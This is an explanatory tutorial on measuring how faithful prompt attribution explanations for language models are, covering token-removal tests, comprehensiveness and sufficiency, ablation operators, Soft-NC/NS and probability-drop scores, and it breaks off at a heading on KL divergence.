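# How to evaluate the faithfulness of prompt explanations for generative models: probability shifts, word frequency and semantic similarity

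## What a prompt explanation claims and how it is tested

A large language model replies to a prompt by continuing the text, but the reply does not show which words of the prompt produced it. Prompt attribution methods try to identify the parts responsible, either by scoring each part of the prompt or by picking out a few. A developer may need to know, for example, which phrase set off a harmful reply or whether a person's name steered the model toward a stereotype.

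*XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "Write a story about a doctor and his patient". An attribution that selects "doctor" and "patient" amounts to a claim that these two words influenced the model's story more than the other seven did. An obvious way to test this claim about the model is to remove the two words and see how much the output changes. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding how to measure that change.

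### Tokens, outputs and scores

Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words but sometimes pieces of words. A tokenizer can split "spending" into "_sp" and "ending", an example from *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an open-source explanation library from Meta. Assuming one token per word does no harm for the doctor prompt, which then has nine tokens.

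Write *x* for the prompt and *y* for the output, a sequence of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_ℓ. Generation is autoregressive: the model produces one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the whole prompt and everything it has written so far. The chain rule of probability turns these steps into a probability for the complete output:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

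Here *y*_{<t} stands for the output tokens before position *t*. Suppose a story opens "The doctor smiled", and the model gives those three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The opening then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. The probability of a full page of text is too small to work with easily, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Miglani and colleagues use this sum directly. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) divide it by ℓ, which puts long and short outputs on the same scale.

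The simplest attribution method removes token *i* from the prompt, recomputes the log-probability of the same output, and takes the drop as the token's score. This works badly on the doctor prompt because a model can roughly infer "doctor" from "patient" and vice versa, so neither word scores high on its own. Chang and colleagues argue that removing one token at a time would give "his" the highest score, which is clearly undesirable. They instead look for the set of *k* tokens whose joint removal lowers the output's probability most. Other methods score tokens using gradients, or a simple model fitted to many altered prompts, and select the *k* highest-scoring tokens. Whichever method is used, the *k* selected tokens are the explanatory tokens, and the test treats them all alike.

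### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two separate, and the doctor prompt shows why. Any reader would pick "doctor" and "patient", so an explanation that names them is plausible, but that is no evidence that it is faithful. The word "story" may have had the most influence on the output, by fixing its form, length and opening line. In that case, an explanation that named "story" would be more faithful even though it seemed less plausible.

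Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that reads well but has nothing to do with how the model reached it. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use this system make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer, yet the highlights don't show how the model reached that answer. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance can measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from the evaluation because, they argue, anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. They also exclude human-made answer keys, since those record what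 a model *should* have used, and wrong outputs need explaining as much as right ones.

Measurements also show that a method can do better on one of the two properties and worse on the other. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which annotators had marked the passages that support each answer. It compared several ways of scoring the input words of a classifier (a model that picks one label from a fixed list), including attention, the weights a network uses internally to combine its inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on many altered inputs. Attention agreed better than LIME with the human marks on five of the seven datasets. But on all seven, the classifier lost more confidence when the words LIME ranked highest were removed than when those attention ranked highest were. On movie reviews, agreement with people was 0.417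 for attention and 0.280 for LIME, while the average loss of confidence was 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or even for a particular input.

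### The removal test, step by step

A highlighted prompt is a claim about which parts of the prompt matter. Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasing the highlighted parts as a stress test of that claim. For generated text, the test works as follows.

1. Record the prompt *x* and the output *y*, here the nine words and the story the model wrote from them.
2. Take the *k* explanatory tokens. In the example *k* = 2, and the tokens are "doctor" and "patient".
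3. Ablate them: delete them, mask them or put something else in their place. Deletion leaves "Write a story about a and his". Call the result *x*′.
4. Measure the change, either by rescoring or by regeneration. Rescoring keeps the old story and computes *p*(*y* | *x*′). The evaluator feeds the story's own tokens to the model one after another and reads off the probability of each (the usual name is teacher forcing). Regeneration lets the model write a new output *y*′ from *x*′, and the evaluator compares the two texts.
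5. Do the same with *k* tokens drawn at random from the prompt, and compare the two changes.

Rescoring shows how much less likely the old story has become. It doesn't need a second text, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Regeneration shows what a user would have received instead, and it works even when the model returns only text. However, many systems pick each token partly by chance, so two stories can differ even when the prompt is the same.

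The random draw in step 5 is the baseline, and the other figures mean little without it because almost any deletion changes something. Chang and colleagues masked three tokens per prompt in a set of general instructions and rescored the outputs of LLaMA-2, a seven-billion-parameter chat model. They report the probability ratio, which is the probability of the original output under the ablated prompt divided by its probability under the full prompt. The ratio was 0.549 for the tokens their method selected, a loss of about 45 per cent, and 0.842 for random tokens, a loss of about 16 per cent. A fair part of the larger loss therefore comes from removing any three tokens.

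A single random draw is an unreliable baseline for a short prompt. Nine words make 36 possible pairs, and 15 of them contain "doctor", "patient" or both, so about two draws in five include at least one of the words that supposedly matter. Averaging over many draws makes the baseline more stable (DeYoung and colleagues average over ten runs), but it stays fairly high for a prompt this short.

The amounts removed must also match. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that two measures fail to ensure this. Both keep or drop each token at random, using its attribution score as the probability. A method with higher average scores therefore keeps more of the prompt in one test and removes more in the other, which can improve its results regardless of how well it ranks the words.

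### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Removing the explanatory tokens is half of a pair of tests. The other half keeps them and removes everything else. DeYoung and colleagues gave the pair the form that most later work uses. Let *m*(*x*)_j be the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted label *j* on input *x*, and let *r* be the words the explanation selects:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

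$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

In another invented example, a classifier calls a film review positive with probability 0.95. Removing the selected words lowers the probability to 0.60, so comprehensiveness is 0.35. Keeping only those words gives 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both scores are good because the words mattered and were nearly enough on their own. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. If the review praises the film twice and the explanation selects only one of the two passages, that passage may be sufficient, but deleting it changes little because the other remains.

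The size of the effect can also differ between the two. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.437 against 0.081 for random scores. Its sufficiency was 0.389 against 0.487, a much narrower advantage. (These are averages over cuts of between 1 and 50 per cent of the words.)

In these formulas sufficiency is a loss, so a *low* value is good, which confuses many readers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much of the original output survives in both tests, so high sufficiency and *low* comprehensiveness are good, the reverse of DeYoung and colleagues. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the names "disruption" and "recovery" for what happens to the probability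 of the correct next token under the same two operations. Readers need to know which direction is good before they can interpret a score under any of these names.

### When the output is a long text

A classifier has a short list of labels, so an evaluator can compare the probability of the original label before and after the removal. A text generator with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, can produce roughly 10^470 different replies of 100 tokens. It will almost certainly write a different string after the removal, and the evaluator needs to know whether the difference amounts to a changed word or a changed subject.

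One option is to treat the original output as the label and rescore it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this when it removes the top-ranked tokens step by step and recomputes the log-probability of a fixed response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that classification is then the special case where the output is one token long. The other option is to generate a new output and use a similarity measure to reduce the two texts to a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call any function that does this a scalarizer, and they list several for models that return only text.

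Long outputs are also harder to explain than labels because different parts of the text can depend on different parts of the prompt. Miglani and colleagues studied why a model continued a description of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, with the hobbies "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The name "Dave" scored +0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking. In a single score for the whole list, these two would nearly cancel, hiding a stereotype that is visible in the separate scores. Rezaee and colleagues partly avoid this problem by explaining one chosen sentence of the output at a time.

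There is also no ground truth against which to check a prompt explanation. Although annotators can mark the phrases that make a review favourable, they cannot identify the words in a prompt that made a model set its story in a rural clinic.

The measures fall into three groups. Probability measures rescore the original output under the ablated prompt and calculate how much its likelihood drops. Word overlap measures count the words and word sequences that the original and regenerated outputs share, usually with BLEU or ROUGE, two scores developed to evaluate machine translation and summaries. Semantic similarity measures compare the meaning of the two outputs, usually by turning each into a vector of numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

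Chang and colleagues group BLEU and ROUGE under "word frequency", but these metrics measure word overlap between two outputs. This differs from frequency bias in explanations, where a method selects certain words or marks more often than the model's reliance on them warrants. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, count how often an attribution method selects each kind of token as the most important one. They trained classifiers on random sequences of full stops and commas with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and no reason to prefer either mark. One widely used method, Integrated Gradients, still picked the full stop more often than the comma. A method could therefore score well on word overlap and still select some punctuation marks too often.

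### The inference and what it assumes

The test assumes that if the model relied on the explanatory tokens, removing them should change the output more than removing the same number of random tokens. For tests that rescore the original output, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) states that removing highly attributed inputs should make that output less probable. Evaluators then reason in reverse, inferring from a large change that the explanation is faithful.

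The backward step assumes that the output changed because the prompt lost information, not because the prompt was damaged. Removing "doctor" and "patient" can leave a prompt like "Write a story about a and his", which is ungrammatical, and a model might respond by asking what the user meant. The original story would then score as very improbable, and the explanation would look excellent, mainly because the prompt no longer made sense.

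The random baseline accounts for some of this, since random deletions damage prompts too, but not always as badly. Deleting the first "a" and "his" leaves "Write story about a doctor and patient", which is clumsy but clear, while deleting the two nouns leaves the sentence incomplete. Some of the gap between the explanatory tokens and the random ones may therefore come from damaged grammar, and how much depends on how the evaluator removes the tokens.

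## Removing tokens from the prompt

An evaluator can remove "doctor" and "patient" from the doctor prompt in at least five ways, but none removes only the meaning of those words.

Deleting tokens from a prompt moves the later tokens forward. For example, deleting two tokens from a nine-token prompt can leave "Write a story about a and his", where "and" has moved from seventh place to sixth and now directly follows "a", which hardly ever happens in English. Deletion only requires editing the prompt, so it works even on commercial models that return only text.

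Attention masking leaves the tokens in the prompt but blocks other tokens from using them. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, build a representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights determine how much each one contributes. If the evaluator sets every weight on "doctor", the token at position six, to zero, the other words keep their positions but receive no information from it. This requires access to the model's internals.

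Some evaluators replace each removed word with a filler token, such as a mask, unknown-word or end-of-sequence token. The prompt's length and the other words' positions stay the same, but the model still uses the filler when it processes those words. BERT and similar models learned by filling in masked words, so mask tokens are normal input for them. Generative models learned by predicting the next token, usually in text without masks. Their training data does contain end-of-sequence tokens, but at the ends of documents, so one in the middle of a prompt may signal that the prompt is over.

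Evaluators can also set each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model, to zero. The model may not treat this as a missing token, because no ordinary word has a zero embedding and a model learns only through training to treat a value as uninformative.

The last option is to have a second language model suggest words that fit, which might give "Write a story about a man and his dog". This preserves the prompt's length, token positions and grammar. However, the new story will differ from the old one partly because the replacement introduced a dog. Also, if the second model replaces "doctor" with "physician", almost none of the original word's meaning is removed.

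### Unfamiliar inputs

Machine learning assumes that a model will receive the same kind of data in use as in training. An ablated prompt can break this assumption, and researchers then call it out-of-distribution. Such an unusual prompt can change the output, just as broken grammar can. Computing a deletion curve involves removing more and more tokens, which makes the prompt stranger at every step.

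In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a model's accuracy. They took an image classifier with 76.68 per cent accuracy and replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with a constant value. Accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and about 63 of the 76 points lost were due to the images looking unfamiliar to the first network.

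Hooker and colleagues developed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in both the training and test images, trains a new network on the modified images, and checks whether accuracy falls further than when random pixels are replaced. They showed why retraining matters with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carried information, and the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as the useless features were removed, so a completely wrong ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features, 75 per cent of the total, were gone.

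ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one that the explanation was about, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR has a persistent bias toward blurry attributions. The method requires a lot of computation, too. The original experiments used 540 modified image datasets, with five networks trained from scratch for each setting. Few evaluators could train a large language model even once, and the behaviour of a retrained model would reveal little about why the original chat model wrote a particular story.

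Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, share the worry about out-of-distribution inputs but think the usual argument for it is too weak. They say that for one trained model the cause is clear, because the prediction changed when the features did, and that a model for which the ablated input was normal would be a different model. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and on out-of-distribution inputs it may reflect something else.

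Their example is a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the evaluator replaces the word with a mask marker and measures how much the prediction changes. The result depends on the classifier's prediction for the marker alone, which never occurred in the training data for this task. That prediction therefore depends largely on the random starting weights and the designer's settings. Two classifiers with the same training data but different starting weights could make the same prediction for every word in the dictionary, and the same word could still get a different importance score in each.

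Hase and colleagues train the model on ablated inputs so that they are no longer unusual to it. For each training example, they add a copy with between 50 and 95 per cent of its tokens removed at random and keep the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on ablated text. It also changed the faithfulness scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the best explanations found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.78 points on ordinary classifiers and 31.62 on the specially trained ones. They attribute this to strange inputs making it easier to find a set of tokens whose removal sends the model's confidence to an extreme. Retraining a small classifier in this way takes little compute, but for large models the method has the same drawbacks as ROAR.

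### Which operator does the least damage

An evaluator who can't retrain the model can at least choose the removal method that reduces accuracy least. Hase and colleagues compared five methods by removing the same random tokens from the inputs of ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Attention masking and replacing tokens with the mask marker reduced accuracy least. Zeroing the embeddings was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask marker on film reviews, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking. Averaging the prediction over many plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. That may be because the replacement words carry evidence of their own. For example, a model filling the gap in "a ___ film" can easily suggest "great" where the review had "terrible".

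This ranking doesn't hold for models that generate text. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They used three attribution methods to choose which tokens to ablate from film review sentences. They counted an ablated sentence as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99 per cent of the original sentences, so about 1 per cent of unaltered sentences would also count as out-of-distribution. The figures are the percentages of ablated sentences that were out-of-distribution.

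| How the tokens were ablated | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Attention set to zero | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Mask marker | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Unknown-word marker | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Rewriting by another model (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The mask marker, one of the two best choices for BERT, is close to the worst here. The comparison is slightly biased against markers, because a string of them is improbable text regardless of how it affects the model's answer. For a second version of Gemma-2b, fine-tuned on the classification task, no operator put more than 2.3 per cent of inputs out of distribution. The problem is therefore much worse for general-purpose chat models, which are what most users of prompt explanations have.

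Deleting the tokens that KernelSHAP selected produced four times as many strange sentences as deleting those that gradient norm selected. Ranking the two methods by deletion therefore partly compares how much their choices damage the sentence. The random baseline only partly corrects for this, and matching its tokens for word frequency wouldn't guarantee equal damage.

Filling the gaps left by removed tokens keeps the text normal. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned a second model as an editor that fills blanks to change a text's label, for instance from positive to negative. They blank out the 10 per cent of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, let the editor fill them, and add another 10 per cent each time until the classifier changes its answer or half the tokens are gone. A faithful method should need fewer blanks to change the answer. On film reviews, with the fine-tuned Gemma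 and the Pythia-1.4B editor, gradient norm needed 33.5 per cent of tokens blanked on average, compared with 44.6 per cent for random selection. Integrated Gradients (45.7) and KernelSHAP (44.1) did about as well as random selection.

The editor removes information and also adds evidence for the opposite answer, so the test finds the places where a small change is enough to reverse the model's answer. The test only works when there is an answer to reverse, so it can't be used on output such as a story about a doctor.

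### ReAGent: replacement as a way to explain

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) uses replacement words at an earlier stage, to produce the attribution scores. It explains one output token at a time and requires only the model's token probabilities.

The method starts with random scores for the tokens in the context. At each step it picks about 30 per cent of these tokens at random, replaces them with tokens predicted by RoBERTa, and computes Δ*p*, the drop in the probability of the output token. It then raises the score of each replaced token by logit((1 + Δ*p*)/2) and lowers every other token's score by the same amount, where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*). If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, then Δ*p* is 0.4, and the scores move up or down by about 0.85. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The loop stops when the output token still ranks among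 the model's top three candidates after RoBERTa replaces the 70 per cent of tokens with the lowest scores. The final scores are an average over three such runs.

In one example, the prompt describes the writer's arrival in Tennessee, mentions a phone call with a husband, and ends with "I was staying in my favorite city,". The model continues with "Nashville". ReAGent gives high scores to "Tennessee" and "city", while Integrated Gradients also gives weight to the phone call. ReAGent's explanation is more plausible, but showing that it is also more faithful requires a removal test.

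If fluent input matters as much as the out-of-distribution argument implies, replacing tokens with RoBERTa's suggestions should produce better explanations than replacing them with random words. Zhao and Shan tested this on six models, comparing RoBERTa with random words from the vocabulary and random words of the same part of speech. RoBERTa made the method much faster. On the smallest GPT-2 model they tested, the loop stopped after 244 steps on average, compared with 4,041 with random words. But the explanations were not consistently better. On Soft-NC, one of the two faithfulness scores, explanations built with random words scored better on all six models. Perhaps fluency matters less than the argument implies, or perhaps Soft-NC favours explanations built from unnatural input because it also damages the prompt in an unnatural way.

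### Soft perturbation

Zhao and Aletras (2023) introduced Soft-NC and its companion Soft-NS in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. The usual test completely removes the *k* explanatory tokens and treats them equally. If one method scores "doctor" 0.9 and "patient" 0.3, and another reverses those scores, both get the same result with *k* = 2. Zhao and Aletras instead randomly damage every token in the prompt in proportion to its score, so they don't have to choose a *k*.

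Let **x**ᵢ be the embedding of token *i* and *s*ᵢ its attribution score, between 0 and 1. The damaged embedding is

$$\mathbf{x}'_i = e_i\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

where *e*ᵢ is 1 with probability *q*ᵢ and 0 otherwise. The sufficiency test sets *q*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ, so important tokens tend to stay. The comprehensiveness test sets *q*ᵢ = 1 − *s*ᵢ, so they tend to go.

Huang and Chan use this form, in which one random draw determines whether the whole token is removed. If "doctor" has a score of 0.9, it loses its entire embedding in nine out of ten comprehensiveness draws. Zhao and Aletras make a separate draw for each number in the embedding, so "doctor" loses about 90 per cent of its numbers every time. They expect this to keep the input closer to normal because it never has to remove a whole word, but a vector with most of its entries missing doesn't represent any word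 either. Huang and Chan concede that damaging embeddings may produce input unlike natural text.

Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and hard tests on four classification datasets by counting how often each test scored a real attribution method above random scores on the same input. Soft comprehensiveness ranked the real method higher 52.9 per cent of the time, against 39.4 per cent for the hard version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2 per cent for the soft version and 34.9 per cent for the hard one. The soft tests were clearly better, but random guessing would give 50 per cent if there were no ties, so either ties were common or the tests barely distinguished real attributions from random scores.

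These first versions measured the change in the probability of the predicted label. When Zhao and Shan carried them over to text generation, they found that the probability of one particular token in a large vocabulary was too sensitive. Often almost any damage drove it to nearly zero, which made good and bad explanations look alike. They replaced it with the Hellinger distance, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token. If *p*ⱼ is the probability of vocabulary item *j* after the full prompt and *p*′ⱼ its probability after the damaged one, the distance is

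$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{v}\left(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{p'_j}\right)^2}$$

where *v* is the size of the vocabulary. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Take a vocabulary of three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 before the damage and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 after it. The square roots of the first and last differ by 0.39 each, the middle one doesn't change, and the distance comes to 0.39.

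The two scores compare this distance with the effect of wiping out the prompt altogether. Write *H*₀ for the distance when every embedding is zero, *H*₋ for the distance after removing tokens in proportion to their scores, and *H*₊ for the distance after keeping them in proportion to their scores:

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_-}{H_0} \qquad\qquad \text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_+)}{H_0}$$

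NC stands for normalised comprehensiveness and NS for normalised sufficiency. Higher scores are better for both. If *H*₀ is 0.80 and removing the important tokens gives the 0.39 from the example, Soft-NC is 0.49. If keeping them gives a distance of 0.20, Soft-NS is 0.75. Soft-NC can exceed 1 because a partly erased prompt sometimes shifts the output further than an empty one. For longer outputs, Zhao and Shan compute the scores at every fifth token and average them.

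Zhao and Shan used these measures to compare ReAGent with seven other methods on six GPT and OPT models of between about 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. When they averaged the results by task and by model, ReAGent led in 17 of 18 comparisons, and it was the only method that consistently beat random scores. *Noiser* (2025), a later attribution method for language models, uses the same two measures.

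### Equal amounts of text

In the Soft-NC and Soft-NS measures, a method's average score determines how much text the test removes or keeps. Huang and Chan show the effect on film reviews with Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while six established attribution methods got between 0.032 and 0.089. The random scores were high on average, so the test kept about 80 words of each review, compared with 8 to 21 for the established methods. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random, with a Soft-NS of 0.138, and the test kept 62 words for it.

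Average scores can differ widely. ReAGent applies a softmax, so its scores sum to 1 and average 1/36 in a prompt of 36 tokens. Unless the evaluator rescales them first, the sufficiency test keeps about 1/36 of the prompt, the equivalent of one token.

Huang and Chan's corrected versions, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, fix the average at a chosen value π before the test begins. They raise every score to a power α and choose α so that

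$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

for a prompt of *m* tokens. No formula gives α directly, but a computer finds it quickly by trial and error. Say that one method gives four tokens the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.2. In the uncorrected sufficiency test the first method keeps two of the four tokens on average and the second keeps 0.8. With π = 0.5, the first set needs no change (α = 1). For the second, an α of about 0.40 turns the scores into roughly 0.69, 0.52, 0.39 and 0.39, which average 0.5, and now both methods keep two tokens.

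The power never changes the order of the tokens, but it changes the ratios between their scores. In the second set, the top token started out four times as important as the bottom ones and ended up less than twice as important. The test therefore evaluates a slightly different explanation from the one the method produced. A score of zero stays at zero for any positive α, so the first set could never average more than 0.75. To avoid depending on one setting, Huang and Chan run the test for every π from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with 15 random draws each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

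They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two instruction-tuned models, on five tasks. Three were classification: long film reviews (IMDb), single sentences from reviews (SST2) and BoolQ. In the other two the models wrote freely, answering why-questions about short stories (TellMeWhy) or continuing biographies (WikiBio). These are the averages over the five tasks:

| Method | π-Soft-NS, Llama | π-Soft-NS, Mistral | π-Soft-NC, Llama | π-Soft-NC, Mistral |
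|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Saliency | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
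| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

On π-Soft-NS, every method beats random scores, but none is consistently the best. DeepLIFT is slightly ahead on Llama, while Input × Gradient and Saliency tie for first on Mistral.

Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, has the best π-Soft-NC on both models. Its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ, where it scored 2.398, far above 1. Over the other four tasks it averages 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568) and plain attention (0.567). Huang and Chan also used the π-Soft scores to choose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model, which gave it an advantage. On Mistral, all the π-Soft-NC results fall between 0.490 and 0.520. Random scores get 0.499, level with Integrated Gradients, so the measure is not much use for choosing between methods on that model.

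ReAGent ranked first in Zhao and Shan's tests but near the bottom in Huang and Chan's. The second result doesn't refute the first, because the tests used different models and Huang and Chan capped ReAGent at 32 steps to save time. In Zhao and Shan's tests, it needed between 108 and 364 steps on average.

Results were similar for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. Grad-ELLM scored highest on π-Soft-NC with 0.420, just ahead of attention at 0.416, and attention scored highest on π-Soft-NS. On SST2 with the smaller Llama, most methods beat random scores on π-Soft-NS only when π was between about 0.5 and 0.65. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need a lot of context to do the task at all, or whether the attribution methods rank their top few tokens in the wrong order.

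### Fixed and dynamic attention

Zeroing a word's embedding in a transformer removes the word's content and also shifts the attention weights, because the model computes them from the embeddings. Without "doctor", for example, "patient" may attend more to "story". The results above include both effects, which Huang and Chan call dynamic routing. In a second set of tests, they reused the attention weights from the original prompt on the altered one. Under this fixed routing, the other tokens still give "doctor" the same weight but get nothing from it, so the output changes mainly because of the lost content.

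The choice affects the rankings. On Llama, Grad-ELLM drops from first place on π-Soft-NC to seventh of nine, with 0.500, and Value Zeroing leads with 0.532. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM stays first. Several methods consistently beat raw attention under fixed routing, which suggests some of the words a model attends to contribute little to its output.

Fixed routing is useful for finding out what a word contributed in its original context. But a model's attention weights normally adjust when the prompt changes, so dynamic routing comes closer to showing what the model would have written without the removed words, which is the purpose of the removal test.

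## Drops in the probability of the original output

Rescoring gives two probabilities for every token of the original output, one under the full prompt and one under the ablated prompt. Evaluators can combine these into one score in several ways, and two evaluators who run the same test with different formulas can disagree about which explanation is better.

### From token probabilities to a single score

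Suppose the model answers the doctor prompt with a story that opens "The doctor was tired". To keep the arithmetic short, treat these four tokens as the whole output. The evaluator deletes "doctor" and "patient" from the prompt and rescores the opening:

| Output token | Full prompt | Ablated prompt | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.223 |
| doctor | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.079 |
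| was | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.087 |
| tired | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.105 |
| All four | 0.024 | 0.00198 | 2.495 |

Because log-probabilities add up along a sequence, the drop *D* for the whole output is the sum of the drops for its tokens:

$$D = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x') = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \left[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})\right]$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each nat means that the probability has fallen by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. The probability ratio, which Chang and colleagues report, carries the same information:

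$$R = \frac{p(y \mid x')}{p(y \mid x)} = e^{-D}$$

Here *R* is 0.00198 / 0.024 = 0.0825, so without the two words the model is about a twelfth as likely to write this opening. The second token accounts for 83 per cent of the drop in log probability. If that token were excluded, the ratio would be 0.66.

The drop can also be negative, which means that the original output is more probable without a token than with it. In an example from *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, the prompt gave a short text about the Cassini space probe under the label "Passage" and then asked when Cassini was launched. A small Llama model gave a muddled reply that began "1997?". The model had split "Passage" into two tokens, and the second, "age", got a negative score because the muddled reply was more probable with "entence" in its place. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the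 model gave a coherent answer. A negative score can therefore point to a word whose replacement would improve the output.

That method computes a log drop without deleting anything. It averages over every token *v* that could stand in position *i* of the prompt:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid x_{i \to v})}$$

The numerator is the usual probability of the output. In the denominator, *x*_{−i} is the prompt with position *i* left open, and *x*_{i→v} is the prompt with *v* filled in. A language model only predicts from left to right, so the method uses Bayes' rule to work out how well *v* fits the words on both sides. Tokens that would make the prompt ungrammatical get almost no weight, which avoids much of the damage deletion does. However, the method has to sum over the whole vocabulary for each prompt token. The published tests covered only seven prompts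 and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

### Long outputs

If the tokens of a 200-token story lose an average of only 0.05 nats each, the total drop is 10 nats and the ratio is 0.000045. The story seems to have become almost impossible, although no part of it need have changed much. Dividing the drop by the number of tokens ℓ gives the length-normalised ratio:

$$R_{\text{token}} = R^{1/\ell} = e^{-D/\ell}$$

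For the 200-token story this is 0.95, and for the four-token opening it is 0.54. The first ratio is the right one for judging how likely the model is to produce exactly the same text again. The second, a geometric mean, describes a typical token and is the only one that makes sense to compare between short and long answers.

Both ratios rank explanations in the same order for any single output, but they can disagree when an evaluator averages over many outputs. Suppose method A causes a drop of 2 nats on a four-token answer and 10 nats on a 200-token story, while method B causes drops of 1 and 12. B scores higher on the average total drop, with 6.5 nats to A's 6. A scores clearly higher on the average per-token drop, with 0.275 nats to B's 0.155. The methods rank differently because totals give most of the weight to long outputs, while per-token averages give short outputs a large share.

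### KL divergence

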